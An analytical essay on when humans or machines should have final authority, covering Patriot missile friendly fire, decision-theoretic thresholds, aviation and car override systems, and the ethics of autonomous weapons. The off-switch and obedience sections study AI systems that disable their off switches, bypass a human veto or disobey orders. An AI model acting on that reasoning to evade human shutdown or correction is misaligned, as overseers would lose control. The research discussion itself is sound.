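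Mistakes that somebody stopped are even harder to count. CBS-11, whose reporters were with Patriot units in Kuwait in 2003, reported hundreds of false missile tracks, which the Army's published account of the war left out. Patriot units made only two mistaken engagements, so something must have kept the other tracks from leading to launches at aircraft. Alert crews may have stopped them, in which case Hawley's view of their authority is too bleak. Or the tracks may have disappeared before anybody could fire, or the computer may have predicted that the supposed missiles would land somewhere harmless. Nobody outside the Army can tell without a record of each track.

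A mistaken engagement can be recorded as a success. During the Gulf War, Patriots began reacting to false targets on 18 January 1991, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. The first real ballistic-missile attack on the theatre came two days later, yet a wartime Army document recorded that Patriots had intercepted a Scud near Dhahran on the 18th. The soldiers had no part in those decisions to fire. Their units later switched to a manual mode in which operators chose when to fire.

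Counting mistaken shootdowns also leaves out the people who die because a crew holds fire. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that procedure to work, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Patriot units fired no more missiles and so shot down no more friendly aircraft, but the Air Force was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop.

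Armies could use a simulator to compare crews who approve each shot with crews who supervise automatic mode. They could replay recorded tracks whose true identity they now know, and count how many friendly aircraft each group shot down and how many missiles each let through. The crews would have to be as tired and busy as real ones, and most of the tracks would have to be harmless, or the crews would learn to expect an attack.

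## How can one work out who should have the last word?

Even if armies ran such a trial and measured how often crews and automatic weapons make each kind of mistake, they would still have to decide how many missed missiles they would accept to save one friendly aircraft. Decision theory combines error rates with the severity of each error in a single calculation. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to establish how often people err once a machine has made a proposal, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

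### How sure is sure enough

Suppose p is the probability that a danger is real, C_false is the cost of a false intervention and C_miss is the cost of a missed one. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Intervening is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a false intervention, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent, and a system that acts just above it will be wrong in nearly 99 cases out of 100. The harm of each mistake is the extra harm compared with the right decision in the same situation. If braking would only soften a crash, for example, C_miss is only the harm that braking would have prevented.

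In the National Research Council's hypothetical warning system, one alarm in 59, or 1.7 per cent, was true. Under the rule, it would make sense to connect the system to a car's brakes if missing a hazard were 100 times as bad as braking needlessly. If it were only ten times as bad, connecting the system wouldn't make sense, because at least 9 per cent of alarms would have to be true.

The probability p depends on both the sensor and how common the danger is. Suppose a missile is 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to produce a particular radar track. If missiles and friendly aircraft are equally common, the probability that the track is a missile is 98 per cent. If there are 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, roughly the ratio in Iraq in 2003, the probability is about 1 per cent.

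### Comparing a person with a machine

The threshold determines when to act but not who should judge. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a simple criterion for choosing whether a human or automation should detect failures. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

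In the simplest comparison, the last word should go to the human or the machine, whichever causes less expected harm. Suppose a share q of situations is dangerous, and the one with the last word misses a share m of the dangers and intervenes in a share f of the harmless situations. The expected harm per situation is then q × m × C_miss + (1 − q) × f × C_false, where C_miss is the harm from a missed danger and C_false is the harm from a needless intervention. A machine with lower m and f than the human should have the last word whatever the values of C_miss and C_false. Those values matter when one misses fewer dangers and the other raises fewer false alarms.

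A person's error rate also rises as the time available shrinks. In an invented example, a person with unlimited time is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the chance of still being undecided halves every three seconds. If indecision counts as a mistake, the person is wrong 53 per cent of the time with three seconds to decide, 14 per cent with ten and 5 per cent with thirty. A machine with a 15 per cent error rate, however short the time, makes three times as many mistakes as an unhurried person but is the better choice when there are less than about ten seconds to decide.

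Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probabilities to compare a car that warns its driver with one that brakes. When the road is dangerous and the driver isn't braking, either system has to recognise both facts. The warning prevents an accident only if the driver also responds in time:

- Warning: P(recognises danger) × P(recognises driver's inaction) × P(driver responds)
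- Braking: P(recognises danger) × P(recognises driver's inaction)

If the first two probabilities are 95 and 99 per cent, and 55 per cent of drivers respond in time, the warning prevents 52 per cent of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent. But needless braking is worse than a needless warning, because another car may hit the braking car from behind. Suppose there are 1,000 safe situations for each dangerous one, and the computer wrongly classifies 1 per cent of them as dangerous. For each dangerous situation, automatic braking then prevents about 0.42 more accidents than a warning but causes about ten needless stops. If false warnings do no harm, automatic braking is the better choice when an accident is more than about 23 times as bad as a needless stop.

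Inagaki and Sheridan pointed out that a computer could reduce its false interventions by collecting information for longer. Waiting works better for braking than for warnings, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. The same reasoning supports having the F-16's ground-collision system intervene late.

They also considered a blocking override, in which a car stops its driver from changing lanes into the path of a faster vehicle. The computer must first work out what the driver intends, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the lane is clear. It can get either judgement wrong. Their equations assume that these two errors occur independently, but heavy rain or a faulty processor could easily make both more likely.

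### An engine failure on take-off

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, had earlier applied this kind of reasoning to pilots. If an engine fails as an airliner accelerates along the runway, the pilot must decide whether to stop or take off. The standard rule uses V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can abort the takeoff and still stop on the runway. The pilot should stop if the engine fails below V1, and otherwise take off and return for an emergency landing.

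The rule is simple, but as Inagaki (2003) explained in *Adaptive Automation*, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and close the throttles. Each second of delay adds nearly 100 metres to the runway needed to stop an aircraft that is travelling at 140 knots, accelerating at 1 m/s² and able to brake at 3 m/s².

His model allows for false alerts and for pilots who misread a situation. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce some of the same symptoms as an engine failure, and a pilot may hesitate over whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions carry costs that vary with the situation. By comparing the expected losses after an alert, Inagaki reached three results:

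- Well below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed.
- In between, the answer depends on the situation.

In the original paper, Inagaki described this as a proof that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The proof is about the model and doesn't give a speed at which a computer should take over in a real airliner. It also depends on the computer having enough information. If the aircraft is too damaged to fly, continuing after V1 may be fatal, and the pilot may have felt or seen something that no engine sensor measures. One practical advantage of his scheme is that the handover depends on speed, which an aircraft measures well. In air defence, by contrast, the computer may correctly calculate how soon a target will arrive but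 still misidentify it.

An alternative is to help the pilot decide faster. The message "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it when there is little time to decide. Inagaki suggested displaying "Abort" or "Go" instead, and argued that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display changed like this. But when he, Takae and Moray tested better displays, decisions were less accurate than when authority was traded between person and computer. Designers already withhold some information from pilots during takeoff. After V1, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or some 25 seconds have passed.

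Some systems let the operator decide when to hand over control, which keeps the person in charge. Rouse, an engineer whom Inagaki quotes, objected that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably manage without it. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people handled one of their tasks more efficiently when they chose when to use automation. Harris and colleagues found that choosing was less helpful when the workload could change suddenly, and that tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. Sudden changes in workload and tired operators are typical of air defence, so the experiments by Harris and colleagues seem more relevant there.

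### Requiring both to agree

Another option is to let neither the person nor the machine decide alone. Suppose a battery detects 100 aircraft and missiles, 10 hostile and 90 friendly. The person would fire at 90 per cent of the hostile ones and 2 per cent of the friendly ones, and the machine at 95 per cent and 1 per cent.

| Who can fire | Threats missed | Friendly aircraft engaged |
|---|---|---|
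| The person alone | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| The machine alone | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Either of them | 0.05 | 2.68 |
| Both must agree, with independent errors | 1.45 | 0.018 |
| Both must agree, but the person accepts 90 per cent of the machine's decisions | 1.45 | 0.81 |

If their errors are independent, requiring the human and the machine to agree cuts engagements of friendly aircraft to one-fiftieth of the machine's own rate, because both would have to mistake the same friendly aircraft for a threat (0.02 × 0.01 × 90 = 0.018). It also means missing almost one more threat.

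In the last row, the person approves nine out of ten of the machine's decisions to fire, regardless of whether they are right. The battery misses as many threats as it would with an independent person, but it engages 45 times as many friendly aircraft. An outside observer might not notice the difference, since in both cases a person must approve every shot and sometimes refuses.

Under the expected-cost rule, if errors are independent, the battery should require the person and the machine to agree before firing when engaging a friendly aircraft is more than about 1.1 times as bad as missing a threat. It should let either of them fire alone when missing a threat is more than about four times as bad as engaging a friendly aircraft. Between those ratios, the machine should decide alone. If the person merely accepts 90 per cent of the machine's decisions, requiring agreement is better than the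 machine alone only when engaging a friendly aircraft is more than about 10.6 times as bad as missing a threat.

Real crews probably fall between independence and automatic approval. Sorkin and Woods modelled this kind of pair in *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), with a person and a machine monitoring noisy, partly correlated signals. They found that the pair does not perform best when the machine is set to perform best on its own.

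How readily a battery's software should fire depends on how carefully a person checks it. If the machine's threshold is lowered without improving its sensors, it might fire at 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 5 per cent of friendly ones. If the machine acts alone and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, total mistakes rise from 1.4 to 4.6. If an independent person must agree before it fires, total mistakes fall from about 1.47 to 1.18, because the person rejects most of the extra false targets. But with a person who approves 90 per cent of what the machine proposes, the battery would engage about four friendly aircraft. An engineer who lowers the threshold therefore needs to be confident that the person will check carefully. The Patriot crews in Iraq had little independent information and had learned to trust the software.

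### The off-switch game

A human veto can also make things worse. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied the question with a simple model. They were concerned about future artificial-intelligence systems that might disable their own off switches, since a machine that is switched off can't achieve its objective. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

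1. It can act at once, bypassing the person.
2. It can announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the person always knows which case it is, waiting is worth 8 on average, because the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though the action is probably good.

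If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. That is more than 4 only if e is less than one-third. A person who errs 10 per cent of the time raises the value to 6.8, and one who errs 40 per cent lowers it to 3.2. More generally, a veto is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the good it blocks.

The value of waiting depends on which cases the person stops, not how many. In this example, a perfect supervisor presses the switch in 20 per cent of cases, and waiting is worth 8. If lightning disabled the robot in a random 20 per cent of cases instead, waiting would be worth only 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about what the person wants and the person's decisions tend to reflect what they want. Neither condition holds in their example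 of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it, so a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

They also modelled people who make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In the example above, such a person might block 27 per cent of the good actions but allow only 12 per cent of the bad ones, where much more is at stake, and waiting would be worth about 5.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticised the particular assumptions about beliefs and errors as typically unrealistic. It gave a solution for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, in which the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

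A robot with too much confidence in its estimates is difficult to correct. Designers could make it very unsure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence becomes ineffective, especially when it has many options.

The game leaves out a good deal. It lasts one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of further information. If there were another source, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, collect that information and then decide for itself. The person in the basic game also knows the true value of the action, whereas an air-defence crew may know only what the computer displays. The machines in this history do not reason about their switches. An Airbus's computers follow rules that engineers wrote years earlier, so the engineers should do this calculation when they decide whether to give the pilot an override.

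### Should a machine ever disobey?

A robot that follows every order can't do better than the person giving the orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a robot that infers what a person wants from a series of orders, then does what seems best. They proved that the best such robot outperforms a blindly obedient one on average if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot has the right model of what the person might want. In the long run, it obeys only when the order is the best available action. The more mistakes people make, the more disobeying them eventually helps, but the longer the robot takes to interpret their orders.

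That result depends on the robot's model correctly identifying what the person cares about. Suppose a car's software chooses routes only by travel time and fuel, and the driver asks for a road that is slower and uses more fuel, to avoid a school at closing time. That road can't be best under any weighting of time against fuel, so the software treats a sensible order as a mistake. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

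They also found a way for a robot to check its own model. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and records how often its model would have led it to take the ordered action if that order were the only one it had seen. If the model is right, one version of their robot should agree with nearly all the orders when judging them this way. If it often disagrees, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. This check improved results when the model lacked relevant features and did not worsen them in the long run when it had them all.

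Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience. The proofs concern simulated people whose errors follow a neat formula, so they don't show how often a real machine should refuse. But the point about missing features applies to existing overrides, such as a speed limiter that holds back an overtaking driver because it doesn't account for an oncoming car.

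### The cliff edge

All these calculations take the person's error rate as given. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argued that people often err because control is divided between them and the machine. Automation that can do most of a task leaves the operator to monitor it and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring for long periods, lose practice at the task, and come to rely on a machine that nearly always works. They then have to take over in the situations that were too difficult for the machine.

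Their solution, the "cliff-edge" principle, is that designers should keep the person in active control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and then go straight to full automation. Until then, designers should use the same sensors to give the operator better information, as Young and Stanton had already proposed for cars.

In the off-switch example, if a person who is actively involved errs 10 per cent of the time, their veto raises the value of the decision from 4 to 6.8. If months of passive monitoring raise the error rate to 40 per cent, the same veto lowers the value from 4 to 3.2.

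Young and Stanton allowed two exceptions. Machines can take over small parts of a task that need little conscious thought or a faster response than people can give, such as stability control in a car. Safety systems can also stay in the background until someone needs them. Automatic emergency braking and the F-16's ground-collision system seem to fit the second exception, because the driver or pilot does the whole job until the last moment. A Patriot crew supervising automatic fire is much closer to the arrangement Young and Stanton oppose.

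Their requirement of perfect reliability is harder to defend. No air-defence crew is perfectly reliable either, and in the three-second example the machine was wrong 15 per cent of the time and the person 53 per cent. Young and Stanton acknowledged a similar objection for cars, citing an estimate by Kalra and Groves that introducing automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They replied that such estimates may leave out the accidents that automation causes by making people worse at their jobs. That is a fair reason to measure how well the person and the machine perform together, but not to wait for perfection when they already perform better together than the person does alone.

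### Choosing the costs

Better measurements could in principle settle the error rates, but not how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missile that reaches a ship would kill 20 sailors on average, and the approaching track might instead be an airliner with 200 people. If every life counts equally, the crew should fire only if the probability of a missile is above 200/(200 + 20), or 91 per cent. With equally good radar data, the threshold falls to 9 per cent if the alternative is a military aircraft with a crew of two. It is 67 per cent for the possible airliner if the captain values each of the ship's own sailors as much as five strangers.

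Choosing to minimise expected cost is also a value judgement. Sheridan and Parasuraman discussed other criteria for deciding between human and machine. A well-known alternative in decision theory is to avoid the worst possible outcome. Under that rule, the captain would hold fire in the airliner case even if he were 99 per cent confident that the track was a missile, because 200 deaths are worse than 20.

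Even when there are no deaths to compare, the answer can depend on what is measured. In a study Inagaki describes, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the response to a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power station. The operators finished soonest on average when the computer announced each step and gave them a limited time to veto it. Their mental workload was lowest when the computer acted first and then told them. Designers have to decide how much extra workload to accept for a faster response.

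An operator may overrule a machine because the operator has information the machine lacks, or because the operator weighs the harms differently from the machine's designers. Better sensors and displays can reduce the first kind of disagreement but not the second. If a manufacturer sets a weapon to fire at a 9 per cent probability that the target is hostile and the captain would require 91 per cent, they can agree about what the radar shows and still disagree about whether to fire. Patriot commanders can already change part of the balance between these harms by ordering "weapons tight" instead of "weapons free". To adjust a threshold in the software as well, they need the manufacturer to tell them what it is and let them change it.

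## Does the case for automatic override extend to killing?

A captain and a weapon's manufacturer can disagree about how sure a crew should be before firing, partly because a mistaken shot and a missed missile kill different people. Automatic braking seldom raises that problem, since a crash is bad for nearly everybody involved. Agreement about the goal is one of six conditions that make automatic override fairly easy to accept in cars and aircraft:

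1. People agree about the goal. Hardly any driver wants to hit the car in front.
2. Sensors can measure the danger, as a closing speed, an angle of attack or a height above the ground.
3. The intervention leaves people safe, in a stopped car or a climbing aircraft.
4. A false intervention is usually cheap.
5. The human is too slow, or unconscious.
6. The person whom the machine overrules benefits.

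No civil system fully meets all six conditions. False interventions injured people on Qantas 72 and contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. When a car brakes for a pedestrian, it mainly protects the pedestrian, not the driver. Strength on one condition can also make up for weakness on another. A carmaker can tolerate a mediocre sensor if most of its mistakes only jolt the driver, but couldn't if each one killed somebody.

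### A missile, an aircraft and a person

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. How many of the conditions it meets depends largely on its target.

| Condition | Incoming missile | Aircraft that may have a crew | Person on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Yes, among the people under attack | Only if the aircraft really is hostile | Often disputed, even on one side |
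| Measurable danger | Mostly | Flight path yes, intent no | Mostly not |
| Intervention leaves people safe | Usually, apart from debris | No, if there is a crew | No |
| Cheap false intervention | Only if nothing with people aboard meets the criteria | No | No |
| Human too slow | Often | Sometimes | Less often |
| Benefit to the person overruled | Yes, the crew | The weapon's crew benefits, the aircraft's doesn't | The attacker may benefit, the target doesn't |

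Automatically shooting down a missile is the closest case to a car overriding its driver. Nobody is inside the missile, its speed and height are distinctive over open sea, and the sailors who lose their say over the shot are the people it protects. But the comparison holds only if the target really is a missile. The Tornado's crew died because a Patriot's computer had labelled their jet as one and nobody noticed the mistake. Whether a weapon should be permitted to fire automatically at missiles therefore depends on how reliably its criteria identify them in the place where it is operating.

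An air-defence weapon can kill even when it correctly identifies its target. An enemy bomber's crew are lawful targets, so this alone doesn't rule out automatic firing, but it removes the main reassurance of the civil systems, that a correct intervention doesn't kill anyone. Radar can't measure intent, and a silent transponder may be broken. Automatic braking also protects the same driver it jolts when it brakes needlessly, whereas firing early protects a ship's crew and puts most of the risk on the passengers of a passing airliner.

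An attack on a person on the ground meets almost none of the conditions for automatic override. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, described in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012), a civilian loses protection by taking part in the fighting only if the act is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, in one causal step, and is meant to support one side against the other. A camera might show a man digging beside a road at night, but not whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a drain. Even if there is a bomb in the hole, he might be a villager trying to remove it.

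Software would also need to be extremely accurate. Suppose 100 fighters are hiding in a town of 10,000 adults. A system that recognises 95 per cent of the fighters and mistakes only 1 per cent of the civilians for fighters would select 95 fighters and 99 civilians as targets.

The argument from speed is weaker here too. Soldiers in a firefight may have only a second to act because somebody is about to shoot them, but a machine with nobody aboard can usually wait.

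### Soldiers who are afraid

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks one of a machine's great advantages is that it can wait before firing. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that future robots could comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. They could hold fire until they had identified a target, even if this meant being destroyed. They could have better sensors, combine information faster, and watch for violations by the people around them. They wouldn't become angry or frightened, and they needn't suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress accept only information that fits what they already expect. Arkin's example was the *Vincennes*, whose crew believed a climbing airliner was a descending fighter.

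He didn't claim that robots would be perfect, only that soldiers set a beatable standard. His main evidence was a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq:

- About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property.
- Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.
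- 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

Those who reported high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians. The figures are alarming, but they don't measure how often soldiers kill people unlawfully, and there is no machine to compare them with. Arkin acknowledged "daunting problems", including teaching a machine to tell combatants from noncombatants, and wrote that it was too early to say whether the project would succeed. (His proposed software would also block unlawful shots.)

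Most of his advantages don't require a machine that decides to fire. A remotely operated robot can be sacrificed just as well, and an unarmed camera can record a war crime. Asaro made a similar reply. Remote control already takes soldiers out of immediate danger, which removes much of the fear, and software that recognises civilians better than people do could advise them instead of replacing them. The *Vincennes* crew, for example, needed a clearer altitude display. The remaining advantages of a machine that decides to fire are that it is faster, lacks the emotions a remote operator would still have, and doesn't depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

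Removing emotion also has drawbacks. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they target, and that using technology to authorise killing and make it routine erodes moral restraint. Arkin's own evidence supports part of this worry. He cites a Second World War finding that only 15 per cent of about 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have questioned how the figure was obtained. Arkin treats the low rate of fire as a military failing, but if the figure is even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and a machine wouldn't share that reluctance. He also lists genocide, punishment and revenge among the reasons civilians die in war. Commanders can have those motives too, and a robot without hatred could still carry out their orders.

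A lower error rate might not mean fewer wrongful deaths. A blog post on the philosophical debate, *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), imagines a soldier who picks an inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time and a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. In 100 attacks each, the soldier makes 20 mistakes and the machine makes five. But if the machine is so cheap and safe for its owner that they use it for 500 attacks, it makes 25. Arkin's comparison is strongest when the number of attacks stays the same, which no one can guarantee.

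### A human decision each time

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would reject the machine even if it did better in that comparison. In his view, nobody may give a machine the authority to start using lethal force, and a person must make an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake "in each and every use of force". He wanted a treaty to make these requirements binding.

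Asaro's argument begins with the law, which requires a commander to distinguish civilians from combatants and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. He argued that these rules impose a duty to deliberate rather than a calculation, so a machine that produced the right answers still wouldn't have done what the law requires. He compared this with a court, where a defendant has a right to question the rules and to have people consider whether they suit the case. He thought no computer, however accurate, could replace the people whose judgement makes the process just.

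He also argued that military authority can't be delegated to a machine, because a machine isn't responsible for anything. A general can delegate authority to a private because the private is a responsible person, and even then the general must supervise. MacIntosh (2017) replied that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from sending a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol, since in each case we send out an agent we don't then directly control. The comparison works for loss of control but less well for responsibility, because a court can try the soldier or the police officer afterwards.

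The comparison with a court is the weakest part of Asaro's case. Under the laws of war, soldiers may generally kill enemy combatants because they are combatants, without considering what each has done, so an enemy in a trench gets no hearing whether a gunner or a computer aims the shell. It is also hard to see why a civilian should prefer being killed by a considered human mistake to being spared by a machine. Anderson and Waxman, two legal scholars whom Asaro criticises, thought that this kind of objection rests on a principle that people either accept or don't. Asaro replied that the law already contains the principle. Even if it does, governments could still consider whether to change the law for a weapon that saved many civilians.

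Another difficulty is how much one "use of force" covers. An officer who approves fire against eight incoming missiles makes one decision about eight targets. A captain who switches a gun to automatic for ten minutes might claim to have made one decision about everything that meets the gun's criteria, and a commander who releases a swarm of drones over a city for a week might claim the same. Asaro plainly means to exclude the drones. He allowed that negotiators might debate exemptions for borderline cases such as defences against ballistic missiles, which carry no people.

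One objection to requiring a human decision is that the human may not really make one. Asaro accepted that somebody who has to approve a stream of targets without enough time or information "may be no better than an automaton". But he thought this was a reason to condemn the design rather than to lower the standard. The person approving a shot needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result.

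That answer is consistent, but it makes Asaro's principle far more demanding than a ban on automatic modes. The Patriot crew pressed the button to fire at the Tornado, but they had too little information for their decision to meet his standard. His suggestion that machines should advise people has the same problem, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything the machine recommends stops few of its mistakes.

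### The right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offered two objections to autonomous weapons. They wanted objections that better technology couldn't remove and that wouldn't also condemn driverless cars.

The first argument is that a computer can't exercise moral judgement, because it follows instructions and nobody can write down moral judgement as a complete list of rules. However carefully somebody drafts the rules, following them mechanically would be wrong in some cases. *Should we stop killer robots* objected that programmers don't have to write the rules, because a machine can learn from examples, which is now the usual way to build such software. A machine may still be unable to learn moral judgement, but the lack of a complete list doesn't settle whether it can.

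Their second objection is that even a machine that always chose the right target would not choose it for the right reasons. Many people would be uneasy about sending a soldier to fight if he obeyed every law of war but didn't care whether people lived or died, and even more uneasy about an army that recruited thousands like him. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles that soldier. It lacks the beliefs and desires needed to act for a reason, so it can't kill somebody because that person is a threat, or hold fire because a child's life matters.

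In a later paper with Michael Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, two of the three conceded that the objection "cuts both ways", since a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, the same concern would favour replacing them with machines. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) goes further and argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is preferable to ordinary soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one.

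Purves and colleagues also accepted that their objection could be outweighed if machines were significantly better than soldiers in other ways. In the invented example with error rates of 20 and 5 per cent, a preference for right reasons would have to justify 15 extra wrongful attacks in every hundred, and it is hard to believe that it could. If the machine and the soldier were nearly equal, the objection might reasonably settle the matter.

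Their requirement is also easier to satisfy than Asaro's, because an operator can approve an attack from the right motive while exercising almost no judgement. For example, a Patriot operator who believes a missile is about to hit the battery and fires to save the crew acts for a good reason, even if he has simply trusted a false label on the screen.

Skerker and colleagues proposed a different source for the widespread aversion to these weapons. They suggested that combatants give up their right not to be attacked only to other agents who can understand the value of a human life. A machine can't understand that, so a commander who uses one breaks the bargain. This would explain why a soldier might resent dying by a robot's choice more than by a sniper's. Skerker and colleagues meant to explain the intuition, not to convince people who reject the underlying theory. Their explanation doesn't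 cover civilians, who never made the bargain, and it gives no reason to object to an automatic gun that shoots only at missiles.

### Somebody to hold responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asked what should happen after an autonomous weapon does something terrible. He imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they don't justify it. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

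Sparrow considered three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** If they warned the buyer that the weapon might choose wrongly, the buyer accepted the risk. And if the machine learns from experience, its choices may be ones that the programmers could neither predict nor control.
- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders an artillery strike is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But this weapon chooses its own targets, and the more freely it chooses, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.
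- **The machine.** Somebody could dismantle it, but Sparrow argued that punishment requires the offender to suffer in a way that we take seriously as suffering.

He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but aren't mature enough to bear full responsibility. He argued that using either leaves nobody who can fairly answer for the deaths, and that fighting a just war requires somebody who can. He thought that killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their families deserve to know who was responsible and why.

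An army that uses such a weapon must therefore either leave the victims with no one to hold responsible or punish an officer for something the officer didn't control. Sparrow did not apply this argument to existing weapons, which he regarded as more like artillery. On that view, an officer who puts a Patriot battery into automatic mode remains responsible for what it shoots down.

Several philosophers have denied that there is a responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argued that the military chain of command already offers a way to divide responsibility for what a weapon does. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, thought our existing moral understanding of war was enough to determine who is to blame. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that courts have long dealt with people who direct others to do harm. *No Such Thing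 as Killer Robots* (2017) calls the idea of a gap incoherent because it supposes that a weapon makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Sparrow's example of child soldiers partly answers this objection, since children make decisions for which we don't hold them fully responsible.

I think the most convincing reply is that an officer can be to blame for releasing the weapon, whatever it then attacks. Somebody who lets a dangerous dog into a playground is reckless even though they don't control whom it bites. An officer who sends an unpredictable weapon into a place full of people is reckless in the same way, and can fairly be punished for it. This reply doesn't cover cases where the officer had good reason to trust the weapon and it still caused an atrocity. Sparrow accepted that wars will always contain accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objected to a weapon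 that would typically produce them. So the dispute depends partly on how often a well-tested weapon would surprise a careful commander, which is an empirical question.

Requiring a person to approve each shot would not entirely close the gap either, as Sparrow noted in 2007. He described a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot has made the final decision but based it on a judgement made by somebody or something else.

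The Patriot shootdowns suggest that responsibility can also disappear when people do take part, if it is divided among many of them. Programmers, trainers and a tactical director each contributed to at least one of the shootdowns, yet Central Command found that the crew had followed procedure in the first case and disciplined nobody in the second.

### Blaming the nearest person

Sparrow was concerned with who deserves the blame, which may not be who gets it. Experiments on cars suggest that people often blame the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and the researchers varied whether each driver was a person or a machine.

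The participants judged how much each driver was to blame in two kinds of crash. In one, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver took over and hit the pedestrian, so only the second driver had erred. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had erred.

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. But they blamed the machine less when it shared control of the car with a human and both made mistakes. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that regulators set safety standards instead of leaving them to the courts.

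A crew that approves a computer's mistaken target is in much the same position as the human in the second kind of crash. If people judge weapons the way they judge cars, they will blame the crew more than the software and perhaps more than the company that wrote it. But the participants read short stories about traffic, whereas a military board has months to take evidence and may be more sympathetic to soldiers under fire, as Central Command was in 2003.

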